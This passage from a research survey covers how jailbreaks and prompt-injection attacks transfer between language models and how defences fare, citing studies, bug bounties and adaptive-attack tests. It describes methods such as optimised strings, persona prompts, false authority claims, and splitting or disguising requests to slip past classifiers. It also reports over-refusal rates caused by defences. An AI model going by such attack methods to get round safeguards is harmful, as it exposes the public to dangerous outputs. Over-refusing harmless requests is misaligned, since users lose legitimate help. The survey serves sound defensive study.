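| Vicuna and Guanaco string | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row gives the most commonly quoted rates, which count a request as a success if any of the four strings worked. For each string, the researchers sampled eight replies from PaLM 2, any of which could count as a success, but only one from the GPT and Claude models. PaLM 2's 66.0% therefore reflects up to 32 replies per request, compared with at most four for GPT-4's 46.9%.

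A single string built without GPT-3.5 raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 from 1.8% to 47.4%. Zou and colleagues suggested that the strings worked well on GPT models because Vicuna, one of the models used to build them, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that long searches could reduce transfer, as the string began to overfit its source models.

Rewording requests also got past GPT-3.5's refusals. One of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed, and nearly all of them then worked. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore reflect how weak that model's refusals were.

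### Safety training and failed transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested optimised strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently, much less reliably than earlier researchers had found. Much depended on how developers had trained the target model. The models that had learned safety by imitating example answers refused many unsafe requests when asked plainly, but the strings easily jailbroke them. The models trained by preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, were extremely hard to jailbreak even with strings optimised directly on them.

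If a string built on the target itself also fails, the transfer failed because the target is harder for that search to break, not because the attack lost strength between the two models. Preference optimisation may help because it makes bad answers less likely as well as good ones more likely, though the comparison alone can't establish this.

Preference training doesn't guarantee resistance. Meta trained Llama 2's chat models on human preferences, but Zou and colleagues' universal string worked on the 7B version. A stronger search for such strings might break other models that looked safe in Meade's tests.

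The preprint described such strings as "not universal", meaning that they don't work on every model. They can still work across many requests to a single model. In the published version, Meade and colleagues report that most strings built on imitation-trained models also worked on new unsafe instructions from five domains.

### Which attacks transfer

In 2026, Xu and colleagues compared how well 13 attacks transfer between models. They built prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, and tried them on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows the results for seven of the attacks, averaged over the pairs of models.

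| Attack | General approach | Transfer rate (%) | Transfer ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-Adaptive | Optimised text | 43.42 | 0.46 |
| PAP | Persuasion | 35.83 | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewriting, inside an innocent-looking task | 32.25 | 0.43 |
| PAIR | Revision by another model | 28.37 | 1.34 |
| DrAttack | Human-designed strategy | 11.42 | 2.62 |
| Best-of-N | Repetition | 4.08 | 0.42 |
| CipherChat | Encoding | 3.73 | 0.14 |

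The highest average, about 43%, came from LLM-Adaptive, an optimisation-based attack. It may have avoided the failures that Meade and colleagues found because it works partly on whole prompts instead of relying on a string of gibberish, and because all three targets were open models. The same attack almost always failed when run directly on four newer closed models, so the 43% is a poor guide to closed products.

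A ratio above 1 means that an attack succeeded more often on the target model than on the source. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source is better defended than the target, and they warn that attackers could use advanced models to prepare prompts for weaker ones. The ratio can also be large because the source rate is very low. DrAttack succeeded on 2.5% of requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a 10% success rate on another model would give a ratio of 4.

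CipherChat's rate of 3.73% is also ambiguous. The attack encodes requests without using feedback from the source model, so trying its prompts on another model is much the same as attacking that model directly. The rate may be low because the three target models detected the attack, or because they couldn't decode the requests, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

Attacks that escalate gradually over several turns seem to transfer well. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) built multi-turn attacks on each of several models and replayed them on the others. The attacks worked about as well on the other models as on their sources, even though each replayed conversation included the source model's replies, which might have tied it to that model.

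### Twenty models and two factors

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR 2026), Angell, Brinkmann and He tried to explain why jailbreaks transfer between models. An earlier version, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes the experiments in detail.

The experiment used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 jailbreaks to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT produced 10,329 prompts. Each model generated ten responses to every prompt, for a total of just over two million responses. GPT-4o mini scored them from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT rubric.

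A prompt's strength on the source model is its average score over the ten responses. It succeeds on the target model if the highest of its ten scores there is at least 0.5. Nine scores of 0 and one of 0.8 would therefore give a prompt a strength of only 0.08 on the source, but the same scores on the target would count as a success. Using the highest score also magnifies the judge's mistakes, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that weaker judges tend to overstate transfer.

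To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's activations four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts whose activations were closest to it. If two models organise language in the same way, a question about pasta should have nearly the same neighbours in both. The similarity of models A and B is the overlap between the two sets of neighbour links, G:

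$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

If 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the models share 50 of 150 distinct links per prompt, which gives a similarity of 0.33. Using harmless prompts keeps the models' refusals from affecting the measure.

The researchers then checked how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. They used the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that did not. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect prediction 1.

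Strong jailbreaks were more likely to transfer, and strength predicted transfer better when the two models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity therefore appears to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those six are successive versions of Llama 70B. Models from one family also tend to share training data and safety methods, so similarity might partly reflect similar safety training. Because the measure is based on how prompts rank, it can be high even if very few of them break the target.

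### Making models more alike

To test for causation rather than correlation, Angell and colleagues changed how similar two models were. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and never asked the teacher anything harmful. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safeguards.

They did this for three pairs of models from different families. The largest change came when Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, which raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. This means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. The other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Training on a model from the same family had almost no effect, perhaps because those models were already about as similar as they could become.

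Transfer from the student to the target it imitated increased for all three pairs. For the existing jailbreaks, this means that success on the student had become a better predictor of success on the target. The prompts could not have become more effective against the target, because neither they nor the target had changed.

The researchers also used gradient search to build new strings on both the original and the retrained students. The strings from the retrained students worked better on the target, which is the stronger evidence that making models alike increases transfer. However, imitation changes a model in several ways at once, and the gains in transfer did not closely follow the gains in similarity. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer.

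The experiment fits Zou and colleagues' guess about GPT-3.5, since Vicuna was in effect an imitation of ChatGPT. It also suggests that an attacker could prepare a stand-in for a closed model by asking that model only harmless questions, which would give the company running it little reason to ban the attacker's account. Angell and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers.

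The researchers found that jailbreaks that assign the model a persona transferred far more often than ones that use ciphers. They think jailbreaks in natural language exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models. Some of the difference could also be because smaller models may be less able to decode the ciphers, since 14 of the 20 models have 9 billion parameters or fewer.

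*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* offers an explanation for why image jailbreaks usually fail to transfer between models that accept pictures, even though text jailbreaks often do transfer. Text reaches every model as discrete tokens, but each model converts images into its own internal form, so a picture tuned to one model may have little effect on another. In the paper's experiments, attacks made directly on a language model's internal representations also worked on that model but failed on others. Image jailbreaks can sometimes transfer, however. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report image attacks that beat an older method by about 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

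### From one version to the next

Jailbreaks often transfer between versions of the same model, which should be especially alike. Zou and colleagues found that strings built on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. *One Leak Away* (2025) used only the activations of the original Llama-2-7B to predict whether jailbreaks would work on fine-tuned versions of it. The predictions were right about 75% of the time on a version left out of the predictor's training. A company that adapts an open model for its own product may therefore inherit weaknesses that anyone can study in the original.

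In May 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request when asked directly, but three attacks that need little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

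| Attack | Success rate (%) | Attacker's time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public jailbreak for the preceding model | 100 | 15 minutes |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6 | 45 minutes |
| Text placed at the start of the model's reply | 99.6 | 150 minutes |

The public jailbreak, shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on V4-Pro without any changes. It required control of only the user's prompt, whereas the other attacks also required control of the system prompt, and the last one required control of the reply's opening. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, so the jailbreak tax (the loss of ability that a jailbreak can cause) offered little protection.

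Struppek and colleagues stress that developers cannot repair open weights once people have downloaded them, so a shared prompt may keep working on those copies indefinitely. However, they ran their tests through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could still add a filter or switch to a retrained model.

### Similar models or neglected defences

The DeepSeek result fits two explanations of transfer. V4-Pro may represent language much as V3.2 did and so have the same weakness, or DeepSeek may never have trained the new model against a jailbreak that was already public. Struppek and colleagues favour the second explanation, concluding that any updates to the safeguards had failed to address a known problem.

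The explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations. OpenAI's results suggest that a developer can limit transfer between its own versions, which would be hard to do if similarity alone determined transfer. GPT-6 Astra refused almost all of the jailbreak prompts written for earlier GPT models. In the 2024 results, GCG strings built on Llama-2-7B never worked on Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same release, so closeness between models evidently doesn't guarantee transfer when the target's refusals are strong enough. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also found that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold, which would be surprising if shared representations mattered much more than safeguards.

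Neglect can't explain two of the results. Strings built on the student models transferred better after those models were retrained only on harmless answers, and strings built on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 before anyone had published them. Similarity between models probably explains why a jailbreak found on one is worth trying on another, and the target's safeguards determine whether it still works.

Neglect is the more convincing explanation for why the reused prompt worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because a developer can easily test a new model against public jailbreaks. But blocking that prompt alone would have helped very little, because the false claim of authority worked almost as often and took FAR.AI 45 minutes to develop, only half an hour more than reusing the public jailbreak.

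## Defences tested in the laboratory

Researchers have looked for defences that stop whole families of attack. Some defences change the model's weights, while others screen or alter what the model reads. Researchers report either the attack success rate (ASR) with the defence in place or the percentage by which the defence reduced it, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, a defence that lowers the ASR from 80% to 20% leaves an ASR of 20%, which is a 75% reduction.

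### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to refuse them. In its full form, the developer keeps generating new attacks against the model as it changes. The objective has one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is a request, y is the reply the developer wants, θ stands for the model's weights, and δ is a change to the request, chosen from a permitted set Δ. The loss is high when the model is unlikely to produce y. The inner part searches for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even with that change.

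The result depends heavily on which attacks the permitted set contains. Mazeika and colleagues used GCG to train R2D2, a version of the open model Mistral 7B. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests with R2D2, compared with 88.7% for the ordinary Mistral chat model. But PAIR, which uses another model to revise the prompt, succeeded on 59.9% with R2D2 and 69.5% with the ordinary model. R2D2 also scored 6.00 out of 10 on a conversation test, against 7.60 for the ordinary model. Other differences in the two models' training may explain part of these gaps.

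Because searching over text is slow, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a variant that changes the model's activations instead. It treats the model as two steps: f turns text into activations, and g turns activations into predictions. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

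The inner search may now shift the activations in any direction by up to ε. It can follow gradients directly because activations are ordinary numbers. The researchers shift four evenly spaced layers of the model, each with its own limit. One shift may represent many prompts that would have the same internal effect, including prompts nobody has written yet. Other shifts may correspond to no possible prompt, in which case the model is learning to resist attacks that can't happen.

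### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues tried to make training independent of the attack by targeting the harmful answer itself. Their method, called circuit breaking, trains a model on one set of harmful texts and one set of harmless ones. It compares the model's activations before training, $h_{\text{old}}$, with those of the model in training, $h_{\text{new}}$, and uses a different loss for each set:

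$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \|h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}}\|_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss pushes the activations for harmful text away from the ones that used to produce it, while the second keeps the activations for other text unchanged. Training begins with the first loss alone and gradually gives the second equal weight. If the trained model starts a harmful answer, its activations can no longer produce the rest of it, so the answer breaks off or turns into nonsense.

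For models that already refuse well, the researchers removed the harmful requests from the training examples and kept only the answers. This trains the model on cases where refusal has already failed, which Qi and colleagues found to be a weakness of ordinary safety training.

Circuit breakers lowered the average ASR across nine attacks and the unmodified requests from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%.

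A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate with an attack that sets the model's input embeddings directly. The original tests of circuit breakers had included this type of attack and found success rates of 9.6% and 15.7%. The attack requires access to the model's weights, and Schwinn acknowledges that the finding may not carry over to text attacks.

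Xu and colleagues later tested circuit breakers against 13 text attacks. In most cases the defence stopped most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the share varied with the attack and the model. For CodeAttacker, which disguises requests as coding tasks, it stopped 80% of these attempts on Mistral 7B but only 29% on Llama 3 8B. For ActorBreaker, which escalates over several turns, it stopped 63% on Mistral and 24% on Llama. Zou, Phan and colleagues had designed circuit breakers for single-turn conversations.

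### Reasoning about the policy

Developers can also train a reasoning model to consider its safety rules before it answers, a method that OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. If a user hides a forbidden question inside a story, the model has an extra chance to notice the question while it works out what its answer would contain and which rule applies.

There is less direct evidence for this method than for the others. OpenAI used it on o1-mini, which had the lowest average ASR of the ten models that Xu and colleagues compared. They suggest that policy reasoning helped, but also credit extensive external testing and several layers of safety training, and did not measure each effect separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which they list other safety methods, came within seven percentage points of o1-mini. Comparing two versions of one model that differ only in this training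 would be more informative.

### Screening and altering the prompt

A perplexity filter is meant to catch the gibberish strings from gradient search. It uses a language model to measure how surprising a prompt of n tokens is:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above some threshold. If every token in a prompt has a probability of 1 in 20, for example, its perplexity is 20.

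Chu and colleagues found that such a filter lowered GCG's average success rate from 57% to 9%. It also lowered the rate for requests translated into Zulu from 30% to 4%, but had no measurable effect on the other 14 attacks they tested. The filter probably blocked the Zulu prompts because its model was trained on little Zulu text, so it would presumably block harmless questions in Zulu too.

Gibberish strings are also fragile, and SmoothLLM exploits this. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on every copy and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. If each of five copies independently has a chance q of leading to a refusal, the chance that the majority refuses is

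$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}q^k(1-q)^{5-k}$$

The vote raises the chance of refusal to 94% when q is 0.8, but lowers it to 16% when q is 0.3. Voting therefore helps when random changes usually break the attack, and makes things worse when the attack usually survives them, as a persuasive argument does when a few words are misspelled.

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SmoothLLM against seven attacks. It raised the share of safe replies from 31.0% to 44.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 26.2% for Mistral 7B. The attacks did not include GCG, against which SmoothLLM should do better. Because SmoothLLM's random changes damage harmless prompts too, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 81% to 42% for Qwen and from 49% to 15% for Mistral.

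The easiest defence to add is a protective instruction, such as a reminder in the system prompt to answer responsibly. In Chu and colleagues' tests, a reminder lowered the success rate of each attack by only three to nine percentage points. The effect seems to depend on the model. Xu and colleagues found that a reminder stopped 94% of the persuasion attacks that had succeeded without it on Llama 3 8B but only 1% on Mistral 7B, a difference they attribute to Mistral's weaker safety training. A reminder may help a model apply refusals it has already learned, but it can't replace safety training.

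### Combining defences

No single defence in these comparisons stops every kind of attack. Chu and colleagues tested eight defences separately and then all together, using 16 of their 17 attacks. The table gives success rates in percent for six of them, averaged over the models each attack applied to. Prompt-Guard is a small classifier from Meta that screens prompts.

| Attack | No defence | Reminder | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight |
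| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-Adaptive | 87 | 79 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| TAP | 65 | 59 | 65 | 59 | 19 |
| PAIR | 64 | 57 | 64 | 56 | 16 |
| DrAttack | 63 | 55 | 63 | 57 | 36 |
| GCG | 57 | 51 | 9 | 12 | 2 |
| Zulu | 30 | 25 | 4 | 29 | 4 |

LLM-Adaptive was the strongest attack without defences, and Prompt-Guard alone reduced its success rate to zero. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the attack's prompts, which all start from a known jailbreak prompt. PAIR and TAP write new prompts for each request, and DrAttack rewords the request itself. These three attacks still worked fairly often against all eight defences.

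*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* studied how best to combine 15 defences that screen the prompt, modify it or screen the conversation afterwards. The most secure combination used all three stages and prevented 97.4% of otherwise successful jailbreaks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but added about two seconds to each reply. A combination without the modification stage prevented 94.6% and added half a second.

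In the second combination, the input guards alone prevented 82.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the output guards alone prevented 83.7%. If the two layers failed independently, together they would prevent about 97% and let about 3% through. But 5.4% got through, nearly twice as many, so some attacks that beat one layer tend to beat the other as well.

The combinations also worked on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where they stopped 85% to 100% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But the study covered only single-turn attacks that the researchers had selected for their success on undefended models, and none was designed to beat the combinations.

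### The Attacker Moves Second

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Most of the defences had originally shown attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

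For each defence, the researchers chose the method that seemed most likely to work: gradient search, reinforcement learning, an automated search guided by a language model, or human attackers. They checked the successes by hand, because an automated attack can exploit errors in the judge's scoring.

Only two of the twelve defences were tested against jailbreaks. The attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers and on 98% against RPO, a protective instruction written by an optimiser. The other ten defences were tested against prompt injection.

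Two of those ten defences train the model to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. StruQ failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign's paper had reported an attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% in the new tests. A third defence, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails to repeat the key. Its paper had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the new attack bypassed it every time and made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy.

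The researchers tested the remaining seven on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which a model uses tools for its user. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in percent. The fixed attack is a standard text supplied with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is an automated search with up to 800 queries.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary task performance |
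| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 30 | 100 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28 | 99 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21 | 95 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26 | 94 | 72 |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15 | 90 | 39 |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28 | 90 | 59 |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 0 | 89 | 58 |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0 | 71 | 39 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the model performed barely half as well on ordinary tasks. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the model calls the same tools again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack got past MELON in 76% of cases without information about its design and in 95% with it, so keeping the design secret would have provided only modest protection.

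Human attackers did even better. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, and the participants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people tried and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

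The researchers left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the design of these systems prevents most of the attacks from succeeding. Such systems can handle only a limited range of tasks.

### Why old attacks flatter a defence

If a defence is tested on a fixed set of attacks, its designers can tune it to those attacks or even train on them, so it may do less well against new ones. Consistent with this, Prompt-Guard stopped prompts derived from well-known jailbreaks but let most newly written ones through.

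Old attacks may also have stopped working for reasons unrelated to the defence. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a filter that did nothing would have appeared to block every attack. The adaptive search succeeded against the same model 75% of the time. Using a general method such as GCG only partly solves this problem if nobody adapts it to the defence.

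Nasr and colleagues note that, years earlier, published defences for image classifiers had also kept failing against attacks designed for them. Adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when it optimised the attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack it had used.

Researchers still test some new defences only against existing attacks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues propose SafeProbing, which pauses while the model is writing and measures how likely the model would be to describe its own text as illegal and unethical. Across seven attacks, Qwen gave safe replies 95.1% of the time with this check and Mistral 98.2%, with almost no loss of answer quality. These results are excellent, but none of the seven attacks was designed to beat SafeProbing. Circuit breakers looked similarly strong until researchers attacked them directly.

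### The cost to ordinary users

The most visible drawback of a defence is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Zou, Phan and colleagues measured it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Circuit breakers raised refusals from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral 7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 8B. For a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, the increase on Llama would mean 40,000 more refusals. General ability scores hardly changed, so they did not reflect the increase in refusals.

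Other researchers use XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about stealing a car in a video game. With RobustAligned, a defence that deletes random parts of the prompt and checks whether the model still answers, Qwen refused 165 of them and Mistral refused 193. With SafeProbing, Qwen refused 18 and Mistral 11. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused none without added defences. The two stronger combinations of defences raised the refusal rate to between 7.2% and 8.0%, and the lightest raised it to 1.2%. These percentages overstate the effect on everyday use, since few ordinary requests sound so suspicious.

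Some defences make answers worse without refusing anything. In the same study, RPO lowered a measure of answer quality by 16.3% while preventing only 2.2% of successful attacks. Others are slow. Xu and colleagues found that Aligner, which rewrites the model's answers, added about 30 seconds per request, while circuit breakers added a fifth of a second.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Defenders can reply that a defence is useful if it makes attacks harder, even if experts can still beat it. Most people who try a jailbreak aren't experts, and a company can ban an account after repeated failures. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, and regard detectors as a useful but limited layer against unsophisticated attackers. They say they tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. But they argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can beat it in a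 day on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips.

In their data, the search against Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a median of 13 queries for its first success with no defence, 14 with spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effort required, especially for PIGuard. A program can easily send 46 queries, though that many might be enough to get an account noticed.

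In the contest, 11.1% of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON, so MELON apparently made attacks much harder. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, 9.3% succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A detector is unlikely to help attackers, so the increase probably reflects differences in who took part and how hard they tried. Such differences could also have exaggerated MELON's benefit.

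The value of the extra effort also depends on whether attackers share what they find. If an expert spends a week on a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the next person needs only a few minutes to use it. The extra effort therefore protects the public for longer if the developer can detect the new jailbreak and update the defence before it spreads.

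## Filters around the model: experiments and bug bounties

A company can update a safeguard classifier without changing the model it protects, so classifiers suit developers who expect new jailbreaks to keep appearing. The best documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name. These classifiers are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

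### From written rules to a working filter

The "constitution" in the name is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. In chemistry, for example, the rules allow explaining what household chemicals do but block advice on acquiring restricted ones. The permitted topics matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden ones might learn to block chemistry in general.

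A language model without refusal training then writes requests and replies for every category on the list. The researchers translate and paraphrase these, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks. They add a pool of harmless material and train the classifiers on the whole collection. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real ones.

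The input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. For a reply of T tokens, its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_k)$$

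Here y is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_k$ is the classifier's estimate of y after k tokens. Each term in the sum grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The other term, with weight λ, helps the classifier stay good at ordinary text prediction.

A live filter can't undo cutting off a reply, so during training the researchers gradually replace $p_k$ with the highest estimate up to token $k$. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the third counts as 0.7, because a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would already have stopped the reply at the second token.

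The output classifier does not see the prompt, so a user might tell the model to reply in a code that makes a harmful answer look innocent. The researchers therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes.

### With and without the filter

In the main automated experiment, from January 2025, the researchers attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thousands of machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's summary, the prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The attacks included techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, and no single technique got answers to all ten test questions.

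The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

Some of the prompts targeted classifiers, but nobody revised them in response to what this system blocked. The experiment therefore has the same weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in tests of other defences. Anthropic's two contests are more demanding tests because participants could adapt their attacks.

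### Two contests

Anthropic ran both contests with HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. The first used an early prototype of the classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited actively participated. The second was a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025.

| | Invited bug bounty | Public challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
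| Estimated hours | 4,720 (range 3,242–7,417) | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Bar for success | One jailbreak gets at least half the detail of an unguarded model on every question | One jailbreak gets a detailed answer to every question |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |
| Money paid out | $95,000 | $55,000 |

No participant in the invited bounty met its success criterion. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report had answers to more than five questions, and no participant had more than six even across all their reports. The best reports mostly exploited the scoring, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by drawing out an answer so long that it happened to include enough of the graded points.

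The prototype was also far too strict to use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat website. A filter that strict should be hard to beat, so the result is weak evidence about any filter that customers would tolerate.

One report at first looked like a complete success, but the researchers traced it to a real weakness in the code around the classifier. A software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply.

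The researchers replayed a tenth of the bounty's prompts to measure the effect of each layer of defence. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model without refusal training and 14% on one with it. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Refusal training made little difference here, probably because participants had already reworded their questions to sound harmless.

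Sharma and colleagues argue that even a jailbreak that works on 60% of questions would be of limited use for a long technical process. If each of ten steps requires a detailed answer, and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer this only as an illustration. A real attacker could retry a failed step with another jailbreak, or look up the missing answer elsewhere.

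In the public challenge, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the winning jailbreaks universal. It judged another borderline because the entrant had to supply part of an answer and adapt the jailbreak for several questions. The other two winners each used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

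Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a product it could have updated them after the first jailbreak.

### What the successor changed

Further testing found that attackers could exploit the classifiers' practice of judging prompts and replies separately. They could spread a request across harmless-looking material, or have the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only next to the prompt. These methods carried a considerable jailbreak tax, with two of them reducing Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the gap between the two scores as worrying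 because it suggests that attackers could find methods with a lower tax.

They built three new systems in turn and compared them with the old design. In the table, a "high-risk" jailbreak gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computation (old design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused (%) |
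| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

The exchange classifier reads each reply together with its prompt, which makes disguised content easier to recognise. It uses more compute because a larger model now has to read the replies.

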